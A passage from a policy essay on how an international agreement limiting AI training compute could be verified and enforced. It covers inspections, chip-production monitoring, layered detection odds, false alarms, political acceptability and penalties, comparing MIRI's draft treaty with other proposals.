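The ratings are judgements, and some seem optimistic. One is the rating for informants, whom Rahman considered a weak safeguard against states. Another is the top rating that mandatory reporting gets for foreign inspectors at every size down to 16 chips, although it can hardly reveal what a cheating government leaves out.

Inspectors therefore need a chain of custody that does not depend on the host's records, and they need to be present. Under MIRI's draft, they would monitor every declared data centre continuously. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and give written approval for each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

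The monitoring equipment also has to come from a source the host does not control. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices. Precise measurements might require one sensor or network tap per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be far cheaper, but the host could hide more work.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler physical limit, in which groups of, say, 128 chips have fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could answer users' questions, which requires moving little data in or out, but the groups could not easily train a large model together. The low-bandwidth training that Rahman modelled would weaken this safeguard.

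MIRI's draft relies on challenge inspections for undeclared sites. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch it and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. If one of 200 suspicious buildings contained a hidden project, inspectors choosing at random would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in a year, so they would need good leads.

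The procedure would also let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious flaw. The Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and at first those two countries are its only members. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft's rule would work against a third country but not against the two countries whose mutual suspicion is the main reason for inspections.

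The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's own intelligence work. Its technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. Each country also promises not to interfere with the others' satellites or deliberately hide things from them. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States would still have the evidence that led it to ask for one, and the veto would add to its suspicion.

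### Governments that make their own chips

Chips from a government's own factories may never appear in anyone else's sales records, so the safeguards have to start at the factory. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need American and Chinese consent, because a country might build up its industry and then leave the agreement. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year.

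The draft goes further by banning research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. The ban would be a remarkable restriction on a large civilian industry. The other proposals focus much less on production. Only two of the eight control exports of chipmaking equipment, and only three include inspections of chip factories.

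Koopmanschap and Barten defend this order of priorities by arguing that a secret factory for advanced chips is not feasible today, and that once one became feasible, it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. That is a good argument about secret factories, but it does not cover a declared factory that understates its yield.

Stored parts are another gap. MIRI's draft requires a register of AI chips and monitoring of new production, but it does not explicitly require a count of the dies and memory already in warehouses. Negotiators could easily add this count, because the draft leaves many details to unwritten annexes.

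### What several layers add

Safeguards against a state can all fail, so the designs combine several. If three channels work independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%

But if the host government controls two of the three channels, for example the customs records and the national chip register, only the third can detect a diversion, and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. Adding more channels that the same government controls would not change that figure.

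More channels also produce more false alarms. Suppose each channel has a 5 per cent chance per year of flagging an honest government for cheating. Inspectors could act on any single alarm, or wait until two channels raise one.

| Rule | Chance of catching a cheat | Same, if the host controls two channels | Chance of accusing an honest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on any alarm | 87.5% | 50% | 14.3% |
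| Act when two channels agree | 50% | 0% | 0.7% |

An agreement with 50 honest members would produce about seven false accusations a year under the first rule and about one every three years under the second. If inspectors initially think there is a one in ten chance that a particular government is cheating, an alarm from at least one channel raises that chance to about 40 per cent, and alarms from at least two raise it to nearly 90 per cent. The second rule is therefore far better for deciding on punishment, but it fails completely against a government that controls two of the channels.

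Inspectors can match their response to the evidence instead of choosing a single rule. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for ambiguous findings: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer checks, then a temporary halt at the data centres concerned, and impose partial penalties. One alarm could justify a question or a visit, while a halt would need more evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the channels fail independently, but two checks that rely on the same manufacturer's keys might both fail if someone steals those keys. One layer can also strengthen another. For example, a government that wants to alter its chips needs engineers, and any of them might talk to an inspector.

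Extra layers help only if they cover every way to cheat. Suppose the three channels have an 87.5 per cent chance of catching misuse of declared chips, but inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A government trying to avoid detection would build the hidden data centre, so the chance of catching it would be close to 20 per cent. A government could also combine the two methods, keeping each violation small enough to escape notice.

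### The cost of assuming too much or too little

Closer inspection requires a country to reveal more. A company's most valuable secrets are its models and training methods, and inspectors would have to examine these to check a training run. Baker and colleagues would run the checks on a small group of computers that both sides have secured. These computers could take in plenty of information but release only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". If human auditors had to see the material, they could volunteer to work in physical isolation. AI auditors might eventually be a better choice, because their memory could be wiped afterwards.

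No such system has yet been shown to withstand an intelligence agency, so governments would probably insist on exceptions. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sites sensitive for national security. This makes the draft easier for armed forces to accept but reduces scrutiny at the sites where a state would most naturally put a hidden project.

The expense depends largely on the smallest project that inspectors have to find, and a limit of 16 chips would cover universities and small companies. The powers needed to find such small projects could also be abused. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking researchers and gathering chips in a few places could help an authoritarian government. They argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, but this will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is realistic.

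Demanding too much can also prevent an agreement. Suppose governments are 20 per cent likely to sign an agreement that would detect 90 per cent of breaches, and 60 per cent likely to sign one that would detect half. The chance of having an agreement that detects a given breach is then 18 per cent with the strict version and 30 per cent with the looser one.

That comparison leaves out what happens when a breach goes undetected. Without an agreement, rival countries would at least all be developing AI. Under a weak agreement, the honest country stops while the cheat continues, so the honest country could be worse off than if it had never signed. How much this matters depends on the threshold. A secret training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model behind those that companies released in 2024, but a hidden project that lasted for years could overtake everyone who had stopped.

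### Whether governments would accept such intrusion

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the agreement would allow. The United States would give up its lead, and both countries would have to let each other's inspectors into data centres run by their most valuable companies.

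Cold War inspections are only a partial precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray departing vehicles but could not enter the factories. Inspectors at a data centre would have to go inside, because they could not learn enough from the gate.

Continuous inspection has domestic precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. These examples show that companies can tolerate permanent inspection by their own government, but they are weaker evidence about inspection by a rival one.

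The draft also gives governments reasons to join. Members could keep their AI chips and buy more, while other countries would be refused both chips and the equipment to make them. Companies would still own their data centres and could go on running existing models. These terms would appeal most to countries that depend on imported chips. They would offer less to the United States or China, which would give up the most.

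A crisis could change what governments are willing to accept. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, both of which led to fairly rapid international cooperation. They think a terrorist attack that used AI, or clear experimental evidence of danger, might have a similar effect. But a crisis would leave little time to develop the technical safeguards, so governments would at first have to rely on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies.

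Scher and colleagues sketch a more gradual path, which begins with joint declarations and moves on to secure communication channels and yearly confidential reports on data centres. The two countries would test verification methods together before agreeing to binding limits. The US–China dialogue announced in September 2026 would fit the early part of this path. Going slowly gives governments time to build trust, but a government that plans to cheat could use the extra time to hide chips.

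### What would happen after detection

Detection deters a government only if it expects a response that would leave it worse off. If a successful cheat gains *G* and a cheat who is caught and punished loses *L*, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

*L* ÷ *G* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished in time. At 87.5 per cent, a loss one-seventh as large as the gain is enough. At 50 per cent, the loss must be at least as large as the gain, and at 20 per cent it must be four times as large. If other countries detect 87.5 per cent of breaches but act on only half of them, *p* falls to about 44 per cent. Hesitation can undo much of what the extra layers achieve.

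Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, a challenge inspection could take another day. In those six days, a project with 10,000 H100s could perform about five times the banned amount of training, by the draft's figures. The process is therefore too slow to stop a single training run, though it would be fast enough against a project that needed years to become dangerous.

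The Executive Council can then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. These decisions need consensus too, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft's final remedy avoids this problem by letting any member act alone on credible evidence. It lists cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as last resorts, and asks other members not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards.

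Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use force, and that saying so openly strengthens deterrence. They cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. All three targeted countries without nuclear weapons. An American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese one in the United States, would risk nuclear war, so each government might doubt that the other would carry one out. The draft's supporters can reply that even a small chance of war is a strong deterrent, but such a threat would be very dangerous if the evidence of a violation were wrong.

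Milder penalties are more credible. The simplest one that Baker and colleagues list is for the other parties to stop complying too. That would remove the cheat's advantage over rivals that had complied, at least if they could catch up. The other parties could also impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or withdraw access to shared AI systems. All of these also hurt the country that imposes them, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

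A government that hides chips also puts its declared ones at risk. If it conceals 3 per cent of its stock, the other 97 per cent is still at sites foreign inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues mention several ways other countries could exploit this, including shutdown switches that each side holds for the other's chips, licences that need several governments' approval, and data centres in third countries. Shutting down declared chips would not stop the hidden project, but it could deprive the cheat of far more computing power than it had hidden. The threat would work only if the cheat could not disable the switches first.
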